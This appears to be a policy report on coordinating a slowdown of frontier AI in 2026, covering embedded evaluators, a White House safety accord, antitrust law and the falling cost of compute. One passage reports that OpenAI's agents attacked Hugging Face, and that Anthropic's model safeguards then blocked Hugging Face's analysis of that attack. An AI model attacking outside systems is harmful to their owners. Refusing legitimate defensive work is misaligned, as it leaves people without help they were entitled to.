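The first is for each frontier developer to host embedded evaluators, who are specialists from outside organisations such as METR with the same kind of access as employees. They would check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents and examine both how it trains its models and the finished product. One company can do this alone, and Anthropic committed to doing so. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The political communication scholar Karpf (2026) objects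 in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties, and Anthropic's evaluators have no such power behind them.

In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Holland & Knight describe one possible agreement, in which a model that can break into software at a certain success rate must pass particular safety tests before its developer continues. Developers could also limit training compute or the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei wrote that some of this would need the government's help, possibly including waivers of competition law.

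The third step is agreement with authoritarian governments, especially China's. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) describes the kinds of agreement Amodei considered. The easiest would be to ban a few dangerous uses of AI or test models for acute risks. Creating a global standards body would be harder, and limiting how fast AI may improve itself would be harder still. He thought a broad limit on AI progress would be the hardest, because a country that broke it could gain so much. Any agreement would need either strong verification or a scope narrow enough that breaking it wouldn't give a country a decisive military advantage.

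The other leaders replied within hours, but only Altman made a specific promise, to admit independent evaluators to OpenAI on the same terms. Musk's whole answer was "Dario is right," and Hassabis called the direction correct and said the details needed working through. Altman added the next day that developers needn't wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before starting, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. After an accident of its own, OpenAI had already paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks, and its largest planned run was reportedly still on hold. No other developer had agreed to match that pause.

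Trump rejected the idea, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". On 14 September he called the premise of a slowdown a "sick conspiracy" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Three days later, Grech (2026) noted in *Dario Is Right* that neither Altman nor Musk had since spoken up for the position they had just endorsed.

The Chinese reaction was hostile too. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Global Times, a newspaper the Communist Party controls, described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep an American monopoly. Amodei's plan gave some grounds for this, since it combined cooperation with tighter limits on chip sales to China. Even so, in September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents,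 so the two governments, like the companies, started with information sharing.

### The White House accord

On 29 September six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump: Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists others who attended without signing, including Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir. The signatories therefore included executives from all five frontier developers that Epoch AI tracks, but none from Amazon or Microsoft, which own much of the compute that developers rent.

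Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls that each company agreed to set up:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
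3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the other three and sees that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. None agreed to train smaller models, wait longer between models or spend less on capability research. Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step", and Amodei called it only "a start".

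Trump said the accord was morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government doesn't appoint the auditors and that the signatories haven't agreed on a single way of testing. Each company hires its own auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it, a contract large enough to give Accenture a reason to avoid offending its client. The fee is small for Anthropic, at about half a per cent of what it was spending on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

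On 3 December the government's AI task force met the six companies and agreed on deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to have a board committee meet to review its compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls are to cover "critical areas" that the parties had not fully defined, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). The deadlines make the accord easier to judge than the 2023 commitments, because outsiders will know by February which companies have hired an auditor, although they may not learn what the auditors found.

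### Amodei's outline for a law

By the end of November Amodei had concluded that voluntary promises were not enough, because one company that ignored them could endanger everybody. His second essay proposes a law for frontier developers only. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* goes through its five parts:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, as well as before selling it.
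- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build its successors, except in safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
- An agency would set capability thresholds that no developer could pass without matching improvements in safety.

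The last two would actually limit speed. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to a cap on compute. Thresholds would let a developer keep growing if its safety work kept up. But he doesn't propose any values for them, and inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can measure capability.

Anthropic has tried parts of this on itself. It postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also bars any new model that advances the frontier from working on later models for 14 days, between a sixth and a quarter of the wait Amodei wants Congress to impose. Amodei calls these measures experiments, so Anthropic can drop them. He described six weeks as "very substantial" when the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

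| Measure | Can one developer do it alone? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Yes | Anthropic has started, OpenAI has promised to |
| Outside audits | Yes | All five frontier developers have promised them |
| A wait before a new model does AI research | Yes, but it loses time to rivals | Anthropic waits 14 days |
| Delaying a training run | Yes, but it loses more time | Anthropic is delaying one, and OpenAI has paused training |
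| A speed limit for the whole frontier | No | None |
| A worldwide speed limit | No, it needs governments | None |

Some critics thought the outline too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". A ban would also remove the need for developers to trust one another, but Congress would have to pass it over the objections of companies and a president who want AI development to continue.

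### The joint statement on cryptography

On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose. Both companies restricted access to the findings and are keeping their methods secret. They promised to move their own systems to newer encryption standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, and to strengthen the safeguards that keep their models from helping with cryptographic attacks. They named no outside body to check any of this, though customers should eventually be able to see whether the systems have changed.

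This is the clearest case of a very small group coordinating successfully. Either company could have published first and taken the credit, and a single careless disclosure would have helped attackers. But secrecy served both companies, which depend on the same encryption as everyone else, and it cost them little commercially. The two companies had done the most to promote a slowdown, but they argued against one in this field because other laboratories could make the same discovery. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research wouldn't prevent this.

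### Why speed limits have not followed

Small groups can make public statements more quickly. Four leaders could answer one another in an afternoon, and two companies could keep a secret and agree on a text. But smaller groups haven't consistently made stricter promises. The sixteen companies in Seoul named a condition under which they would stop, while the six at the White House didn't. The comparison is imperfect, because the companies in Seoul could choose their own conditions and were much further from the dangers they described.

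Many critics attribute the developers' behaviour to commercial interest. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that Anthropic is trying to raise its rivals' costs, since a restriction it has already accepted gives it an advantage once the state imposes it on everyone. The American Conservative adds that heavy regulation would crush new companies. Amodei's proposal to exempt smaller developers answers part of this objection, although a newcomer would face the full rules just as it reached the frontier. Karpf observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. According to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Altman did postpone OpenAI's listing, citing safety, while the company was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

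Commercial interest explains well why audits came before speed limits, since audits cost much less. It explains the calls to slow down less convincingly. Critics have accused the same companies of wanting rules because they are ahead and because they are falling behind, and a motive that fits both positions predicts very little. A leader also doesn't gain by postponing its next model while its rivals carry on, although Anthropic's delay may still bring it some commercial benefit, for example with customers worried about security.

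Government opposition best explains why the accord doesn't limit the pace of AI development. Trump, who hosted the signing, had rejected a slowdown two weeks earlier. David Sacks, who advises him on AI, treated the accord as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility. A different president might have asked for more, and the companies might then have agreed, since the leaders of four of the five frontier developers had just said they wanted a slower pace.

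But the government was not preventing companies from delaying their own models. Sacks had made this point on 12 September, when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for a law, and said that otherwise their appeals were a bid for rules that favoured them. The delays they have reported since the summer have lasted weeks. Google's Hassabis had also endorsed the September essay, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Those models were probably well advanced by September, so the releases don't prove that Google ignored its own advice. But they show why a developer would hesitate to wait much longer than six weeks by itself. Even if the government dropped its opposition, a developer would still have that reason to hesitate unless its rivals also had to wait.

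## When coordination becomes an illegal restraint of competition

A developer would find it easier to wait if its rivals promised to wait too. In the United States, that promise may break antitrust law, which protects competition between companies. The small number of frontier developers increases the legal risk. If two of fifty companies agree to improve their products more slowly, customers can buy from the other forty-eight, but if all five frontier developers agree, customers can't get an equally good model from anyone else.

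In guidelines from 2000, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) once set out "safety zones" within which they would presume collaborations lawful. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that joint research qualified if at least three other independent research efforts could take its place. With five frontier developers, two could have worked together within the zone, but adding a third would have put the group outside it because only two other developers would have remained.

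The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. They began an inquiry into new ones in February 2026 but had issued none by July, according to *The "Safety" Cartel*, a commentary from that month. It also reports that Microsoft owns about 27 per cent of OpenAI, and that Amazon and Google's parent Alphabet have profited from their AI investments. A company that owns part of a rival loses less when the rival wins a customer, which gives regulators another reason to scrutinise agreements between the two.

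### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints that companies have agreed on, so it doesn't cover a developer that slows down by itself. Felstead notes that courts don't find a violation merely because a few rivals watch and react to one another. Two companies that keep prices up without talking, like the pairs in Fonseca and Normann's experiment, can therefore stay within the law, while a larger group that needs to talk risks prosecution.

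Courts judge agreements between competitors in one of two main ways. They treat some as automatically illegal, or illegal *per se*, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. In those cases, a plaintiff has to prove only that the agreement existed, and the companies can't defend it by showing that it did no harm. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

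Holland & Knight argues that a court could see an agreement to slow AI development as a restriction on output because, even if developers sold as many answers as before, customers would wait longer for better models. If the court saw the agreement as only a promise to go slower, a safety motive probably wouldn't make it legal.

The most awkward precedent is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would produce dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. An unnamed antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this ruling may prevent courts from weighing gains in safety against a loss of competition.

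How developers arrange a pause also affects the risk. Felstead examines a proposal by Alaga and Schuett in which every developer stops work on similar models when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. They describe four versions:

- Developers promise nothing, and each pauses under public pressure. This carries little legal risk.
- Developers sign a contract to pause together. A court could well treat this as illegal in itself.
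- Each developer signs separately with the same auditor and promises to pause if the auditor reports a failure anywhere. One company's failure still stops another's work, but objective tests and an independent auditor make the rule of reason more likely.
- A law requires the pause. Obeying it doesn't violate antitrust law.

For the version with a shared auditor, Felstead draws on a 1984 case about American college football. Teams must agree on some rules to have a game at all, so the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason. It still struck down the colleges' limits on televised games, so an agreement can fail even under this more lenient test.

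The White House accord is legally safer than any of the shared pauses because each company hires its own auditor and no company has to stop when a rival's model fails. Amodei's second step, which includes common limits on the rate of progress, is much more like the contract.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after four leaders backed a slowdown, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent every paying subscriber in the country. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes them as AI users in Florida and California. Meta, whose chief executive had rejected a slower pace, is not a defendant.

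Scripps News (2026) reports that the subscribers date the agreement mainly to the leaders' statements of 12 September and trace its beginnings to the employees' open letter in July. They say a slowdown reduces the value of their subscriptions because AI will improve more slowly than it would have under competition.

The plaintiffs accept that AI has safety risks. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They argue that the law doesn't allow competitors "to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*), which is almost exactly the argument that defeated the engineers in 1978.

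The subscribers' first difficulty will be proving an agreement. Musk's "Dario is right" contains no promise, and Altman promised only to admit evaluators. But courts can infer an agreement from what companies do. On 14 November Judge Noël Wise, in the same court district, let buyers of computer memory (DRAM) proceed with a claim that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron had jointly cut supply. The three companies, which had over 91 per cent of DRAM revenue, said they had chosen independently. The Vanguard USA's *DRAM Antitrust Suit vs Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Moves Ahead* (2026) reports that Wise replied that the allegations were more like "hawks flying in formation" than hawks watching each other.

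The memory buyers could cite production cuts and a price rise of 171.8 per cent in a year, but an appeals court had upheld the dismissal of an earlier case against the same companies in 2022. The AI subscribers can cite public statements by the AI companies' leaders, but they have much less evidence that any of the companies has reduced supply.

The plaintiffs also have to show that they were harmed. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a recent case in which consumers said that Google's agreements to be the default search engine had held back innovation. Judge Rita Lin dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that they would otherwise have had better search options. The AI subscribers could have similar trouble, since Google released four new models within about two months of Hassabis endorsing the essay. Anthropic's postponed training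 run is better evidence of delay, but Anthropic presents it as its own experiment, and the plaintiffs don't object to decisions that a company makes independently.

In October, the subscribers opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let it separate, according to a 16 November report (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The procedural ruling did not decide whether the companies had made an illegal agreement.

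### Can preventing a catastrophe promote competition?

Lawyers disagree about whether an agreement to slow down would be illegal. *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) reports David Lawrence's argument that an agreement preventing a catastrophe can increase output, because a catastrophe would destroy the industry's ability to supply anything.

An agreement to slow down could increase expected output if it reduced the risk of disaster enough. Suppose, for illustration, that developers going at full speed would supply 100 units of AI services a year, with a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that stops all supply. Their expected output is 80 units. An agreement that cuts supply to 90 units and the risk to 5 per cent raises expected output to 85.5. But if the risk at full speed were only 10 per cent, expected output without the agreement would be 90, so the same agreement would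 reduce it.

Lawrence's argument avoids part of the problem in the engineers' case because it is based on output rather than safety, and antitrust courts already consider output. But the companies would have to persuade a court that the danger was large enough, and developers themselves disagree about that.

Lawrence also refers to ancillary restraints, which are limits that a lawful joint project needs in order to work. For example, someone who sells a shop may promise not to open another next door, since otherwise nobody would pay much for it. Developers could perhaps similarly defend a short pause if they needed it to complete joint safety tests. An open-ended limit on development speed would be harder to defend as a side condition of a joint project.

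Loupia also reports that John Bergmayer thinks the companies have limited their own options by how they described their plans. The subscribers' complaint cites Amodei's call for "coordinated pacing". Holland & Knight thinks a court would view companies more favorably if they promised to invest jointly in safety while each set its own timetable. But that agreement would be weaker, because it wouldn't oblige any company to slow down.

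### The European car-emissions cartel

Another lawyer in Loupia's article, Roger Alford, warns that developers could be accused of fixing quality, much as other companies have fixed prices. In the closest precedent, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million (about $1 billion) in 2021. Daimler also took part but paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

The carmakers had agreed on the size of the tanks for AdBlue, a fluid that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust, and on how far a car should travel between refills. Each could have cleaned its exhaust better than the law required, but knew from the agreement that the others wouldn't compete by doing so. The Commission treated the arrangement as a cartel because it restricted technical development, even though the carmakers hadn't fixed any prices. It also told the companies that some of their cooperation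 was lawful, such as standardising the opening through which drivers refill the tank.

The case shows that competitors can break the law by agreeing to hold back a technology, as AI developers would in a slowdown. But a slowdown would have nearly the opposite purpose, because it would limit capabilities that might endanger the public, while the carmakers limited a feature that protected it. The carmakers also acted in secret, whereas AI developers have discussed a slowdown openly. A closer equivalent would be an agreement not to test models for longer, or build stronger safeguards, than an industry standard requires. To avoid this, developers should write common safety standards as minimums that anyone may exceed.

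European law also allows companies to defend an agreement by proving that it brings benefits and gives consumers a fair share of them. That might help AI developers more than American law does. But an American waiver wouldn't protect them in Europe, where they also sell their models.

### A waiver, a statute or official guidance

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". By October, the companies had gone further and approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that some senators had already tried to put an AI exemption into the annual defence bill. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which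 he would agree to one.

Antitrust officials have been sceptical too. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern.

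Kanter is probably right about most safety work. Two developers that test each other's models, or warn each other about a flaw, face little antitrust risk if they don't discuss prices or release plans. Officials have encouraged this kind of exchange before, announcing in 2014 that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. But that statement doesn't settle whether competitors may agree on how fast to develop a product or when to release it.

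The experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, mostly opposed an exemption but wanted guidance. The Justice Department already offers some through business review letters, in which it tells companies how it is likely to respond to a plan. But Felstead points out that private plaintiffs can still sue. A favourable letter would not have prevented the subscribers from filing their case.

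A statute could give firmer protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 already puts joint research ventures under the rule of reason. Ventures that notify the government can limit any damages to the plaintiff's actual loss, instead of three times that amount. Developers could probably use this law to design safety tests together, but it excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product. Felstead suggests adding an exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and remain open to review.

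The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill that copies the antitrust exemption in a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information. It would protect companies that exchange information or assistance to deal with a "frontier model risk", while still allowing the government to ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. The exemption would cover a warning about a dangerous model, but it isn't clear that a promise to stop training would count as "assistance".

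ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) ask for a general safe harbour, starting with information that is old, aggregated and not strategic. Those conditions work well for wage or price surveys, but they would exclude many safety warnings, which are useful because they are recent and name a particular model.

### The case against a pact of leaders

If a slowdown worked as its supporters intend, every developer would keep its place while safety research caught up, so the companies now in front would stay there. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, told NPR that a privately coordinated slowdown would "lock in the advantage" of those with the most compute, capital and customers. Alvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner, said that companies shut out in this way can only sell themselves to an established rival or close. David Sacks,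 Trump's AI adviser, has raised the prospect of a duopoly and a cartel, according to Loupia.

The leaders would also save money. The American Conservative argues that they could cut spending without fear that a more aggressive competitor would overtake them. If Anthropic had spent a quarter less on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, it would have saved about $1.5 billion.

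Even the safety measures could help hold a cartel together. The American Conservative compares embedded evaluators to the published rates that American railways once lobbied for, which prevented any railway from secretly offering a customer a discount. An evaluator that confirms that nobody is racing likewise prevents developers from secretly breaking their agreement, whatever the agreement's purpose.

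Critics also fear that a few companies would gain too much power. As the government comes to depend on them, it will have more reason to protect them from failure. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face couldn't analyse the attack with Anthropic's models because the models' safeguards blocked the work, so it used GLM, an open-weights Chinese model. If rules set by the leading companies had kept such models off the market, Hugging Face would have had to rely on those companies for its defence.

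In the Washington Monthly article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse", but they propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington has better leadership.

These objections are strongest against a freeze that also binds smaller developers. If only the leaders slow down, they give up some of their advantage by letting followers catch up, which a normal cartel tries to prevent. But leaders who saw followers approaching would have a strong incentive to ask for the limit to cover those followers too, and could cite safety as the reason.

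### Rules that the developers don't write

Amodei's November proposal addresses part of this by giving the decisions to Congress and a public agency. Developers that obey a law aren't conspiring, so the antitrust problem disappears, but they could still influence what the law requires. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, complains that Amodei has consistently asked for the kind of regulation that favours Anthropic.

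Amodei would also exempt smaller developers. The American Conservative finds a precedent in the plan that Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, promoted during the Great Depression. Swope wanted government-backed trade associations to keep prices high, and his plan exempted companies with fewer than 50 employees. Exempting small firms therefore doesn't prove that a scheme is harmless to competition.

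A better test is how much the rules cost a company that is growing towards the frontier. Accenture's contract to evaluate Anthropic is worth $200 million a year, which is 4 per cent of the price of the $5 billion cluster in the earlier example. A newcomer that could afford the cluster could probably afford the evaluator. For a company the size of MiniMax, the same bill would exceed a year's spending on research compute. A threshold set well above companies of that size would remove much of the cost objection.

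Independent evaluators are meant to reassure the public that the rules aren't just for show. Karpf doubts they would stay independent if the developers paid them, and compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. Evaluators who earned much less than the engineers working beside them would also be tempted to apply for engineering jobs. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative objects to its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. A government could weaken these ties by choosing the evaluators and paying them from a levy on all frontier developers, but it would still have to recruit from a small field in which many people know one another.

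| Option | Antitrust risk in the United States | Effect on speed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral steps | Low, if there is no agreement behind them | Slows one developer | That developer loses ground to its rivals |
| Joint safety research | Usually low, under the rule of reason | None directly | Developers can go on racing |
| Narrow waiver | Low for whatever it covers | Could allow a shared pause, if it is worded to do so | Binds only the companies that join, and they set the terms |
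| Legislation binding all frontier developers | None for obeying it | Could slow all of them | Congress has to pass it, and foreign developers may be outside its reach |

The first two options are available now, and the other two need Congress or regulators to act. The Trump administration opposes a slowdown, and its FTC chairman is suspicious of an exemption. For now, American developers that want a binding limit on one another's speed can't get the government to impose one, and they risk prosecution or a lawsuit if they agree on one themselves.

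## How falling costs let more developers reach a given capability

An agreement to slow down would bind only the developers who joined it, and every year it gets cheaper for everyone else to build what those developers have today. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give an example from image recognition. Training a program to correctly classify 93 per cent of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test collection, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell nearly fourfold each year.

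Over the same years, frontier models kept getting more expensive because the leading developers put the savings from falling costs into better models and also increased their spending.

### Cheaper chips and better software

Epoch AI estimates that, after inflation, the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49 per cent more computing performance each year from 2023 to 2025 (90 per cent interval 36 to 66). Performance per dollar barely changed until the middle of 2024, then grew at a rate that would double it in about a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The estimate uses the chips' advertised peak speeds, and it prices Google's and Amazon's own chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, which is probably less than an outsider would pay.

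Better software has cut costs faster than better chips. Researchers measure software progress by how much less training compute a developer needs each year to reach the same capability, whether through better algorithms or better data. The estimates differ enormously:

| Source | Yearly fall in the compute needed | How they got it |
|---|---|---|
| A study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 times | Statistical model |
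| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 9 times (range 3 to 40) | Models with the best algorithms at each date |
| MIRI | 16 times (median) or 60 times (weighted average) | Cheapest model to reach each level |
| Epoch AI | 10 times (80 per cent interval 2 to 50) | Judgement based on earlier studies |

The first figure comes from a comparison in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, and the second from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The third comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours strict limits on AI. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a researcher picked a level of capability, found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and measured how fast the compute requirement fell. Repeating this for many levels gives many rates, and the average of 60 depends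 on how the researcher weighted them.

Anson Ho explains why such numbers are unreliable in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the source of the tenfold estimate. Few models reach any given level of capability, so one unusual pair can distort the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of more than 200 million in a year. Statistical models use more of the data but rely on assumptions. One, that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, is plainly untrue.

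It is also unclear what the software gains consist of. DeepSeek's V3 came out nearly six years after OpenAI's GPT-2. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year, V3 should have used compute a million times as efficiently as GPT-2, yet the two models' algorithms don't look that different. Ho offers two explanations, and both affect who benefits from the gains.

Some methods improve efficiency more in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of over 20,000 times. This is a very long extrapolation, but if the pattern holds, developers with small budgets benefit much less from the same method.

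The other explanation is better training data, including text written by stronger models. Compute estimates normally count only the model being trained, not the one that wrote the text. Part of the measured software progress may therefore depend on another developer having already paid for a more capable model, and that part would shrink if leading developers stopped making their models available.

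### Copying a model's answers, or the model itself

Distillation can save a great deal of compute when the aim is narrow. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the abilities of Google's language model BERT for 3 per cent of the training compute. Broad ability is harder to copy. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with smaller models that learned from its answers:

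| Model | Active parameters | Mathematics test (MATH) | Graduate science test (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's score on the mathematics test but less than half of its score in science. From this and similar cases, Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer match a stronger model's broad abilities with several times less compute, but not ten times less. Unlike cheaper chips, distillation doesn't bring new savings every year, because once a student model has learned what its teacher can do, the developer needs a better teacher model or research of its own to improve it further.

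Developers who use open weights don't have to pay to train a model. The parameters of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Two ordinary servers with eight H100s each have enough memory to hold them, and would cost $800,000 at the $50,000 per chip assumed earlier. According to Epoch AI, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months this year. A developer who buys these servers therefore gets close to frontier capability for less than a thousandth of the price of the $5 billion cluster described earlier.

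Running a model is getting cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given test score falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Anyone with a copy of an open model can also train it further. *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation published by NDTV, describes how researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used them to improve an open model from Alibaba. By combining distillation with open weights, they avoided the need for a large cluster or OpenAI's help.

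### How long a smaller budget takes

Suppose that reaching some level of capability costs C today and that the cost falls by a factor of k every year. After t years it costs C/kᵗ. A developer that can spend B gets there when C/kᵗ has fallen to B, which gives

t = ln(C/B) ÷ ln(k)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies this to a model that costs $1 billion to train today.

| Yearly fall in cost (k) | What would produce it | Years until it costs $100 million | Years until it costs $10 million |
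|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49 | Cheaper chips alone | 5.8 | 11.5 |
| 3 | Cheaper chips and the low end of Epoch AI's range for software | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 10 | Cheaper chips and software progress of 6.7 times a year | 1 | 2 |
| 15 | Cheaper chips and Epoch AI's best guess for software | 0.9 | 1.7 |

The wait depends on the logarithm of the budget, so it grows more slowly than the budget shrinks. In this table, a developer with a tenth of the money waits twice as long. The wait depends just as much on k, and nobody knows its value well.

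Past price falls best fit the row for k = 3. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of that, which implies that the cost fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year. DeepSeek's V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, was a better model, and cost a seventh as much to train. That implies a fall of at least threefold a year, or between fourfold and fivefold if both training runs are priced at rental rates. However, both cases predate most of the gains from teaching models to reason step by step.

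Distillation shortens the wait once. If it cuts the compute needed by a factor of five, the developer with $10 million waits 2.7 years instead of 4.2 when k is 3, and 1.3 years instead of 2 when k is 10. Budget growth has a continuing effect, so a developer that starts at $10 million and doubles its spending every year would wait 2.6 years when k is 3.

Other factors lengthen the wait. The formula covers only the final training run, and a developer that has to find its own methods may spend ten times as much on compute in total. The formula also assumes that efficiency improves equally at every scale. If better methods make small runs only 1.5 times as efficient each year, as one estimate cited earlier suggests, the developer with $10 million waits 5.7 years even with cheaper chips.

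### Why the leaders still arrive first

Pilz, Heim and Brown separate two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that a given capability costs less to reach, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, which helps the leaders as well as everyone else. The next table shows both effects. It assumes that k is 3, that a follower always spends $100 million on a run, and that the leader starts at $1 billion and multiplies its spending by 3.5 each year.

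| Years from now | Cost of today's frontier model | What the follower's run would cost at today's efficiency | What the leader's run would cost at today's efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $100 million | $1 billion |
| 1 | $333 million | $300 million | $10.5 billion |
| 2 | $111 million | $900 million | $110 billion |

Shortly after the second year, the access effect lets the follower train today's frontier model. But by then the follower is further behind the frontier than when it started, because the leader's training run has grown from ten times the size of the follower's to more than a hundred times.

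Leaders also tend to get improvements first. They employ many of the researchers who make these improvements, and they publish less than they used to. OpenAI described the design and training data of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues add that some abilities appear suddenly once a model is good enough, so the leader may be the only one selling them until costs fall again.

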